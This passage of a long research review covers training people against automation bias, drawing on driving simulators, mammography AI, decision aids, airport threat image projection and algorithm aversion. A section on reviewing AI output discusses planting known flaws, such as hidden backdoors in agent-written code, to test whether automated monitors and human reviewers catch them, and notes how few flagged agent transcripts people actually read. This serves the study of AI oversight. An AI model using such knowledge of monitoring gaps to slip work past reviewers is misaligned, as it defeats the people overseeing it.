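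This seems to conflict with the 3M result. The 3M trainees got feedback on whether they should have taken over in a developing traffic scene, whereas the AAA course gave feedback through questions and answers. Drivers may need to practise the decision as well as learn the facts behind it. The 3M exercise also closely matched its test, which could explain much of the difference in results.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, came closer to exposing drivers to failures. They studied 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance. Twelve went through eight simulated situations at the systems' limits, including one where the car might not detect a motorcycle ahead and another where it might follow the markings into a closed lane. Another 12 read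 owners' manuals, and the last 12 read a short illustrated guide on a tablet. Within a week, everyone drove a real car for 30 to 40 minutes, mainly on highways.

Compared with the manuals, the simulator training made no significant difference to how often or for how long drivers used the systems. Drivers who had read the short guide switched each system on about 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manuals. Zhang, Guo and colleagues treat this as safer engagement, which is debatable, because frequent activation could mean either that drivers kept taking control back when they should or that they just used the systems more. The drive couldn't show whether simulator training prepared anyone to deal with a failure, because the researchers could hardly stage one on a public road.

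Teaching drivers about an automated system's limits may even make them slower to take over. DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), in *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, compared three groups in a simulator. Drivers taught about the system's limits took over more slowly than untrained drivers, while those taught about their own responsibilities took over about as fast as the untrained drivers. The group taught about responsibilities also took fewer glances of three seconds or longer at a side task than either of the other groups when there was no sign of trouble on the road.

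Drivers who have learned a list of limits may try to match the situation to the list before they act. If so, the list would help when the situation develops slowly and is easy to recognise, as it may have been in Beggiato and Krems's simulator, but would otherwise delay them.

### Watching the road and crashing anyway

Instruction and supervision can fail even when the driver is looking in the right place. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments for Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car that followed another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the automated car's path.

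Reminders to supervise the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Given the sample size, the true rate probably lies between about 19% and 39%.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers didn't understand that they needed to act. They apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. By contrast, Manzey and colleagues suggested that the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in. It's hard to look at a stationary car straight ahead and not notice it, although where someone looks doesn't prove what they have understood. If the drivers noticed the obstacle and still left it to the car, their error resembles strong automation bias.

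The crashes show that a driver can be told about the limits, hold the wheel, watch the road and still wait too long. The instructions may still have helped, since more drivers might have crashed without them. Failure exposure is meant to give drivers what these drivers lacked, a real expectation that the machine may do nothing, but Victor and colleagues didn't test such exposure. They recommend designing cars that either don't depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to share control.

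*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that users' understanding of how cruise control works influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it didn't. Training that aims only to lower trust may therefore not improve drivers' reactions to failures.

### When there is too little time

Some failures happen too fast for an accurate belief to help much. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which 32 drivers faced two malfunctions. In the first, the system reached its limit on a bend, and every driver strayed into the oncoming lane. They first had to put their hands on the wheel, so they took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to react by steering. A car at 100 km/h travels 33 to 48 metres in that time.

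In the second malfunction, the car braked for no reason, which drivers call phantom braking. Only seven of the 32 drivers overrode it by pressing the accelerator. Sixteen had received the kind of information that real manuals contain, so at least nine of them failed to override the braking. Practising the movement might have helped, but the study didn't include such training.

Drivers who experience phantom braking on the road may learn to avoid the system altogether. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver said a car had suddenly braked from 80 to about 40 miles an hour on a clear day. The driver didn't use the automation for about a month afterwards.

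Cars with Level 3 automation let the driver do something else and are supposed to avoid such surprises by signalling when the driver must take over. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, tested training for these takeovers in a simulator with 48 newly licensed drivers in China, divided equally into three groups. The first group learned only how to use the system. The second also studied its limits, the effects of distraction, real crashes and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the same lessons as the second, then practised four takeovers and received feedback on speed and accuracy after each.

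In the test, drivers did arithmetic or a memory task until the car announced that they had to take over in six or ten seconds. Compared with basic instruction, the lessons alone shortened the average reaction time by 0.85 seconds and the lessons with practice shortened it by 0.82 seconds, so adding practice evidently didn't make drivers any faster.

Practice seemed to make drivers watch the road more before the car asked for help. Those who had practised looked at the mirrors and roadside more, and completed fewer side tasks, than those who had only had the lessons. This may be safer, but it leaves drivers with less of the free time that Level 3 automation is meant to provide. Trust didn't differ between the groups, so Wang and colleagues think the practice improved skill without changing trust.

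These drivers had to respond to a takeover request, which is easier than noticing without a warning that the system has missed something. They had all experienced one such request before the training began, so later requests were not new even to the group given basic instruction.

### Feedback, time and resemblance

The clearest successes so far are the Berlin training with missed alarms and the 3M exercise. In both, trainees found out during practice that they or the aid had missed something. They also had some time to think, because the simulated capsule drifted out of range gradually and the 3M scenes lasted 14 seconds. And the failures they practised on closely resembled those in the test.

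Feedback probably matters most when people can't otherwise see the failure, as with those in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never learned the right answers. The AAA experiments suggest that feedback on facts may not be enough for drivers. Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023) found that an interactive guide improved drivers' steering during takeovers compared with a written one, and that it led them to monitor more when the automation was less reliable. But interactive training differs from reading in several ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

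It's less clear how closely training has to resemble the real failure. DeGuzman and Donmez found that responsibility training had additional benefits for the events it covered. Zhang, Kim and Brennan saw signs that training in a car helped most in similar situations and that videos helped across a wider range, but they consider these findings inconclusive. If resemblance matters a great deal, a course that covers eight failures prepares drivers for little beyond those eight.

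Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation*, proposes an experiment comparing two kinds of driver training. One group would train only in routine situations, and the other would also meet extreme conditions and system failures. About a month later, both groups would face situations from the training and new ones. The paper gives the design and hypotheses but no results.

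### Training clinicians with wrong readings

Radiologists have more time than drivers, but they may not find out for months that they overlooked a tumour, if they ever do. A teacher could give them this feedback at once by using old scans with known outcomes. A trainee could read a scan with a wrong AI suggestion, decide, and then see the true diagnosis.

The best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography prepared radiologists with correct advice instead of failures. In the experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To make the system credible, the suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) calls a training set. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

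| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

After 10 correct outputs, the believer in the Bayesian illustration expects an error rate of about 0.7%, but the actual rate in the rest of the experiment was 30%. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time.

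With a modest change, this study could test failure exposure. Researchers could make the AI wrong on three of the first 10 mammograms for half of the radiologists, show everyone the correct ratings, and then compare the groups on the other 40. They would have to report separately how often each group accepted right and wrong suggestions, because radiologists who learned to ignore the AI would also avoid its mistakes.

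Training would probably be better if it included cancers that the AI misses. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports on a study of 60 mammograms in which the AI missed 14 abnormalities and wrongly marked 14 other cases. Where the AI missed an abnormality, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) than those who used it. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggest that readers may dismiss the AI's false alarms. If so, false alarms need less training time.

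There are many proposals for training clinicians. The American College of Radiology describes how hospitals could collect their AI system's misreadings for teaching. Residents might review brain scans that the system had flagged for bleeding, say whether they agreed, and explain why. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable to automation bias and recommends teaching them about AI's limits early. The AuntMinnieEurope opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* complains that radiology training never covered how AI affects the person reading scans alongside it.

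There appears to be no controlled evidence that such teaching works. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. Eight residents assessed 150 chest X-rays with AI support, and the researchers measured whether they could overcome its errors, which they did once the errors were large enough. But the researchers were studying the effects of AI support on residents, and didn't test whether practice with wrong readings makes them better at catching later ones. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, even the size of the problem is uncertain in ultrasound, because no comparable experiment has yet exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

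### Practice with AI advice

Jones and colleagues' experiments in effect exposed users of a language model to its failures. When participants received feedback, they were far less likely to accept later advice from a model that had been wrong than from one that had been right.

However, each participant had practised with a model that was either always right or always wrong, so they could have done well by accepting all of its advice or rejecting all of it. Real assistants are right about most things and wrong about some, and users have to tell which is which. Anthis and colleagues mixed successes and failures, but they measured how much people would pay to use the tool, not whether people accepted good answers and rejected bad ones.

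Suppose that an AI system is right with probability *r*. A user accepts right advice with probability *a* and wrong advice with probability *b*. Whenever the user rejects the advice, their own answer is right with probability *u*. The share of final answers that are right is then

*r* × [*a* + (1 − *a*)*u*] + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*)*u*.

In the following invented example, *u* is 60%, and practice with errors makes the user more sceptical:

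| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Final accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Final accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 95% | 80% | 89.4% | 72.2% |
| After practice | 85% | 50% | 87.6% | 74.8% |

The practice reduces acceptance of wrong advice (commission errors) by 30 points, three times as much as it reduces acceptance of right advice, yet it makes the user of the better system less accurate overall. A researcher who reported only the fall in commission errors would call the practice a success with both systems.

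To avoid this, a practice phase should mix errors with correct answers of the same kind, so that users can do well only by checking. It should give them the means and time to check before they answer, and then show them the correct answer. The practice may also need regular updates. Practice built around miscounted letters, for example, would be of little use once models could count them, and might leave users looking for that mistake and missing the system's current ones.

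## How long the effect lasts

An operator may work with an aid for months before it makes a serious mistake, so training that wears off within a week would be of little use. The best evidence on how long one failure affects people comes from the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which covers two hours.

### Two hours after a failure

The researchers trained 88 engineering students on the simulated capsule and randomly divided them into four groups of 22. All used the version of AFIRA that also carried out repairs. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis. It came after five correct ones (half an hour) in two of the groups and after 20 (two hours) in the other two. In one group of each pair, AFIRA had also given a wrong diagnosis at the start.

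Reichenbach and colleagues described the same 88 people in their 2010 conference paper, so the two publications count as one experiment. They add that the researchers told all the students that AFIRA was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to cross-check every diagnosis. The experiment therefore measures the additional effect of a failure on people who had also been warned.

The researchers estimated that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure, although the last rating before the second failure seems to have come after only 15. Trust never reached the level found among students who had seen no failure. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

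Over the two hours, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't. Nearly everyone checked a lot, but students who hadn't seen the failure skipped about three times as many necessary readings (8.0% against 2.6%). This gap showed no clear sign of narrowing as trust recovered, and Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. The extra checking seems to have added little time, since the two groups took about the same time to accept or reject a diagnosis.

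Two hours may be too short for the effect to fade. In the earlier Bayesian illustration, a user has reason to keep checking until the aid has given about 200 correct outputs, which would take 20 hours at the pace of this experiment. With only 22 students in each group, the researchers could also have missed a gradual decline.

### Extra checking without proven protection

The numbers of students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session were:

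| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The students who had experienced an earlier failure made significantly fewer commission errors across both session lengths. This suggests that experiencing a wrong diagnosis first-hand makes people less likely to follow the next one, and it is better evidence for this than the 24-person experiment of 2008.

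But nearly all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions, where chance alone would rarely produce a split of six to none (p ≈ 0.02). After 20 correct diagnoses the split was three to two, which doesn't show whether the protection had lasted or disappeared. With so few students, the true effect of the early failure at two hours could plausibly be anything from about 23 percentage points fewer errors to 14 points more.

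The gap between the groups also narrowed, as errors rose from none to two among students with an earlier failure and fell from six to three among students without one. Students in the longer sessions had dealt with 15 more faults, and this practice may have made them better at spotting a diagnosis that didn't fit. Both changes may also be due to chance.

The extra checking lasted for two hours, but lasting protection from error has not been shown. If the true error rates were the 20% and 5% in the last column, a study would need about 65 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at any one session length.

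It's also unclear how the early failure prevented errors in the shorter sessions. More thorough checking might have prevented the errors of the six students who didn't finish checking, but not those of the five who opened every necessary reading and still followed the aid. Manzey and colleagues don't report which groups these students came from, so the early failure may have made students check more, pay more attention to what they saw, or both.

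### Trust when an aid's reliability changes

Trust recovers in other settings too. *The more you know* (2019) describes two driving experiments in which malfunctions of an automated car reduced trust, but trust recovered during the same drive. Lee likewise concluded from her experiments on a simulated plant and a partially automated car that error-free experience can restore trust lost after a fault.

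An aid can also get better or worse gradually, for example after a software update or as its data go out of date. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) studied this with 80 people online. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, which was hard because the split was always 51 to 49. They then saw an aid's answer and could change their own. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy changed in steps of 10 percentage points, rising from 50% to 100% for half the participants and falling from 100% to 50% for the rest.

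Participants rated their trust every ten images, and the ratings didn't change significantly in either group. Their behaviour changed a little. When the aid disagreed with a participant's first answer, the share of cases in which the participant switched to the aid's answer rose by about two percentage points per step if the aid was improving and fell by about three if it was getting worse. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

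These participants were not told which answers were right. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the task with another 80 people and gave the correct answer after every image. Trust again stayed about the same throughout, although they had expected it to follow the aid's reliability. People whose aid had started out perfect trusted it more for the whole session, even when it was right only half the time. Holland and Neyedli suggest that the good start had made these people complacent.

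That conclusion needs some caution because the statistical test behind it has 452 degrees of freedom, far more than a comparison of two groups should have in a study of 80 people. The researchers may have treated repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. They also measured participants' accuracy instead of how often they checked the aid's answers. A participant who accepts the aid's answers at a constant rate will become less accurate as the aid gets worse, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that participants had become careless.

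Still, the flat ratings are hard to reconcile with the sharp drops in trust that other researchers have seen after a single failure. The results may differ because the Berlin students could work out the right diagnosis themselves, so a wrong one stood out. People who can barely tell blue from orange have little alternative to the aid, and may not care much when it errs. Trust ratings seem to be a poor guide to when people need more training, because they recovered among Berlin students who were still checking carefully and didn't fall among people whose aid had become useless.

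### Weeks and months

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who experienced an aid's failures in training still check the aid more or make fewer commission errors months later, compared with people who had no such training.

A few studies cover days or weeks. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an influential 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, with a pump fault on the 26th and 40th of the 50 main trials. Three days is long enough to follow trust overnight, but too short to show much about a habit of checking. The 2016 process-control experiment tested trainees a week after training. They still differed in how they responded to failures, so some of what they learned had lasted. But nobody was tested straight after training, so we can't tell how much they had forgotten.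 Beggiato and Krems tracked trust the longest, for six weeks, and some of their cruise-control drivers had still not regained it by the end.

The effect could fade for two reasons. People forget what they practised over time, so an operator who uses an aid once a month may lose the skill of testing its output. People also become more confident in an aid with each correct output, however little time has passed. Someone who reads 50 scans a day with an aid that makes no noticeable mistakes will see 200 correct outputs in four days. An annual refresher course might suit the monthly operator but would come far too late for the person reading scans.

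A proper test of retention would need separate groups for each delay. If researchers tested the same trainees after a day and again after three months, the trainees would learn from the failure in the first test, just as the Berlin students who had only heard a warning seem to have learned from the first missed alarm. Comparing trained and untrained people at both delays would take four groups. With 65 people in each, as in the calculation above, the study would need about 260 participants, three times as many as the largest Berlin experiment.

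### Planting known errors at work

An employer can keep renewing the effect of training by planting known errors in people's ordinary work. The idea predates airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about the efficiency of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports now use it on a large scale. Screeners check X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives. They almost never see a real one, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. A system called threat image projection therefore adds a prerecorded image of a weapon to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image; if not, staff search the bag.

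Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the planted images serve to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measure each screener's performance. At many airports in the European Union, screeners who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they can return to work.

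X-ray screening differs from checking a decision aid in an important way. A conventional X-ray machine gives no advice, so a screener who misses a planted gun hasn't trusted a machine's wrong answer. Planted images mainly correct the belief that there is nothing to find. A closer parallel would be deciding whether each alarm from an automatic explosives detector is genuine. Maguire and Dunn wrote a plan for US aviation authorities to test threat image projection with such a detector, the CTX 5000. One of their questions was whether threat image projection improves and maintains screeners' detection of explosives, but the plan contains no results.

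How often an employer should plant errors depends on how people learn. Suppose a worker will check an aid as long as they expect it to be wrong at least 1% of the time. The Bayesian user in the earlier illustration, who gives every output equal weight, would need to see an error in about one output in 100. A worker who gives more weight to recent outputs, like the average student in the ship-classification experiments by Strickland and colleagues, would need to see one in roughly 40, or 2.5%, which is well within the range that airports use. Both figures assume that workers don't discount an error once they learn that someone planted it.

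### Whether planting improves detection

The largest dataset comes from one European airport, where 728 screeners saw 1.2 million planted images between 2015 and 2019. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed these data in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint.

Screeners who detected more planted images also caught more of the real items. A screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher had nearly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test. From the average success rate of 79%, that would be a rise to about 85%. Scores on planted images therefore reflect some real skill at detection, although screeners detected a larger share of the planted images than of the items in covert tests.

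It's less certain that planted images made screeners better at detection. The average detection rate for these images rose over the four years, as we'd expect if regular practice with feedback worked. But all the screeners worked with planted images, so there was no comparison group. Buser and colleagues point out that experience, other training and better recruitment could also explain the rise, or screeners may have come to recognise the images.

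Screeners could have learned to recognise particular weapons, even if they rarely saw the same picture twice. They saw an average of 345 planted images per half-year, from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. By a rough calculation, someone who worked there for all four years would have seen a typical image only once or twice. However, each weapon appeared in four images, taken from different angles, so the same screener would have seen a typical weapon about five times.

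Planted errors also take a long time to yield a dependable score. Buser and colleagues used a measure of reliability that compares real differences between screeners with random variation. A reliability of 1 would mean that scores reflected only real differences, and 0 that they were pure noise. Multiplying the number of planted images by *k* changes the reliability from *r* to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

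In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, which took 159 images. By the last half-year, reaching 0.7 took 189 images and reaching 0.8 took 324, because most screeners scored so high that their scores hardly differed. Some airports nonetheless reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

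### What planted errors cost

Planted errors are useful only as long as they resemble real ones. In a 2022 study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way. A bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well on planted images and still miss a real weapon.

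The flaws seem to matter less than these percentages suggest. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched the same 600 images, mixed with images of harmless bags. Weapons that appeared to pass through other objects were no easier to find than other weapons, but screeners found weapons lying at an odd angle to everything around them about 6.5 percentage points more often. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted weapons instead of 11.7%.

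A more worrying side effect is that screeners who have only ever seen planted weapons on the screen may take the message that nothing was planted to mean that the bag is safe. The suspicious object could still be real, so Buser and colleagues argue that airports still need covert tests with real items. Similarly, workers who check a decision aid may be slow to believe that it has made a real error if every error they have caught was a test.

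Planting also adds work, because a screener who finds a planted weapon has to inspect the bag again. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the system planted weapons in 2.9% of bags, so these repeat inspections added at most 2.9% more images. The burden would be greater in jobs where each check takes half an hour.

Finally, planting errors involves deception, though it can be fairly open. The screeners at this airport knew that the system was testing them, but not on which bags. An employer who secretly planted errors in an aid's output would mislead workers about the aid's reliability, and they might trust it less than they should. Telling them roughly how many errors are planted, and revealing each one right after the decision, should reduce that risk.

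### People who review AI output

Companies could plant errors in the work of AI systems in much the same way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI developers, whose own AI agents now write most of their code. Developers would insert known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The paper cites baggage screening and US clinical laboratories as precedents. The laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

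Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research report that developers have tested their automated monitors with planted failures, but they found no evidence that anyone had run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Evidence on human reviewers is also scarce in intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on AI for investigators, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible practice. It cites only one directly relevant study, in which ten experts accepted deliberately misleading threat reports as genuine as often as they accepted authentic ones.

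Researchers have planted errors in AI advice to measure the harm, including in the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, but no trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether planting errors in everyday AI output keeps people checking it.

Such a trial would be difficult at an AI developer because people review so little of the agents' work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. If those 50 were chosen at random, a planted flaw that the monitors had flagged would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Flaws scattered across all the agents' work would therefore mostly test the monitors. To test the reviewers, a company would have to put flaws directly into the transcripts they read.

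Even then, results would come slowly. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, 50 reviews a week would include about 75 planted flaws a year. If the reviewers missed a fifth of them, a year's results would show their true miss rate only to within about nine percentage points. The company could plant flaws more often, but reviewers who expect a test probably look harder. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are likely to overstate how much people catch in ordinary work.

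Planted errors in AI output can also hurt people if the reviewer misses them, unlike the images of weapons planted in security screening. For example, a patient could be given a wrong dose, or working software could be left with a security flaw. Before planting such errors, an organisation would need a dependable way to withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer had made a decision, and before anyone could act on it.

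## When correction turns into disuse

An operator who has watched an aid fail can respond by checking its advice or by ignoring it. Ignoring the aid rules out commission errors but also discards its correct advice. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and an operator working alone is right in 75. An operator who ignores the aid then makes 15 fewer correct decisions per 100 cases than one who always follows it.

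### Distrust of a reliable aid

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported three studies in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in slides of Fort Sill with an automated aid. In the first two, students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after watching it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Only students who received continuous feedback on the aid's superiority and couldn't see its individual errors relied on it appropriately. In the third study, students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more. In a related study, 83% of participants chose their own decisions over those of an aid that outperformed them.

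One possible reason is that people without the correct answers judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. If an aid is right 90% of the time, a user is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The aid is right in 22 or 23 of these cases, but a user who trusts their own judgment will count all 30 as the aid's mistakes. The aid then seems to be right only 70% of the time, which is worse than the user's actual 75%. A running score would correct this impression.

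Miscounting can't be the whole explanation, though, because students who could see the aid's errors didn't rely on it appropriately even when they got the running score. Their reaction fits the perfect automation schema.

### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, study the same problem in forecasting. They use "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, and argue that seeing the algorithm err is an important cause.

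In their first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same application data. Before the real test, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some did both, and some skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

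People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Those who had seen both the model's and the human's forecasts also tended to avoid the model, although 83% of such participants across all five studies had seen it do better than the human.

Confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors didn't significantly reduce participants' confidence in their own forecasts. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in themselves and in the model, but most of them still chose the human. Many people apparently want a machine to be clearly better before they let it make a decision for them.

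Pride doesn't fully explain this. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it. They chose the model over a stranger's forecasts more often than other participants had chosen it over their own, so some reluctance to be replaced may add to the effect.

These experiments differ from failure exposure in two ways. First, participants saw a model that was nearly always somewhat wrong, whereas the Berlin students saw an aid that was nearly always right. An average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10 means that the model came within five percentiles only about 18% of the time. Second, participants had to accept all the model's forecasts or none, while the user of a decision aid can normally accept one recommendation and reject the next. The same three researchers reported in 2018 that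 people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

### Replications and recovery

Dietvorst and colleagues asked 410 people online to rank US states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which the model made about half as much error as the participants. Because similar experiments had earlier given weaker results, they repeated this one with 1,036 people and found the effect again. Among people who had seen the model beat them, the effect was statistically significant in the larger experiment but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11).

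Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, likewise describe people's reactions to erring algorithms as robust. But Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle found no sign of algorithm aversion when people chose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. Participants cared about returns, and after errors they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the manager. Perhaps people expect any investor to lose money sometimes, so a loss doesn't look like a malfunction.

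In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. This need not contradict the other findings, because those participants had not seen the algorithm err. People may well appreciate an algorithm at first and turn against it later, as the students looking for soldiers did.

The aversion can also fade. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), participants forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with a forecasting computer available. They had money at stake and learned the result after every round, and their aversion decreased. The researchers had expected this partly because feedback and incentives help people judge their own abilities. A running score may have helped the students looking for soldiers for the same reason, since it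 showed them how often they were wrong themselves.

After an aid fails, further correct outputs would restore some of a user's confidence, but a user who switches the aid off never sees them. Early failures are therefore risky when people are free to stop using the aid. A training course has an advantage because the trainer can require people to keep working with the aid after it fails.

Some disuse has nothing to do with failures. In three experiments by Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, participants guessed whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom looked at it, were less accurate than it was, and were highly overconfident. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent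 Errors in a Target Detection Task*, tested another possible cause, which they call the John Henry effect after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. They hypothesised that the more people have invested in their own performance, the less willing they are to use automation. If people are ignoring an aid for reasons like these, showing them its errors will give them another reason to ignore it.

### Measuring both errors

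Researchers who want to know whether training has gone too far have to measure both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. The cleanest way is to ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and then ask again.

over-reliance = times the person dropped a right answer for wrong advice / times a right answer met wrong advice

under-reliance = times the person kept a wrong answer despite right advice / times a wrong answer met right advice

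*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that used objective measures of this kind. In 20 of them, participants answered before seeing the advice. According to the review, simpler measures mislead because a person can trust a system without assessing its advice, or rely on it without much trust. If the system is very accurate, a person can also score well by agreeing with everything, without being able to tell good advice from bad.

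Four hundred yes-or-no cases with the same aid and user as before show how the two errors trade off. If the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the user's, both are right in 270 cases and both are wrong in 10. Only the aid is right in 90, and only the user is right in 30. The advice can change the result only in the last two groups, 120 cases in total.

| User | Accepts right advice (of 90) | Accepts wrong advice (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 400) |
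|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 30 | 360 |
| Checks well | 85 | 15 | 370 |
| Distrusts the aid | 50 | 5 | 345 |

The distrustful user makes a third as many commission errors as the user who checks well, but also 25 fewer correct decisions.

Right advice that would correct the user is three times as common here as wrong advice that would mislead them. Each percentage point lost in accepting right advice therefore cancels out three points gained in rejecting wrong advice. For an aid that is right with probability *r* and a user who is right with probability *u*, the ratio is

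*r*(1 − *u*) / ((1 − *r*)*u*).

This treats all mistakes as equally harmful. More suspicion is worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more damage than ignoring good advice, as it might for a pilot advised to shut down an engine.

Error rates can also obscure which error does more harm. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students judged 226 of the Fort Sill slides, some with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse (0.27 against 0.13) regardless of the aid's reliability, perhaps because students saw the aid's advice first. This is evidence against the idea that people who see a machine err will always reject it.

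But suppose those figures are the shares of wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected, and that they held for the most reliable aid. That aid would have been wrong on about 23 slides and right on about 203, so students would have made about six errors through misuse and 26 through disuse. With the least reliable aid, the same rates would give about 24 errors through misuse and 18 through disuse. The better the aid, the larger the share of errors that comes from rejecting its advice, even if people reject right advice at a lower rate than they accept wrong advice.

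### Quiz teams and their AI partners

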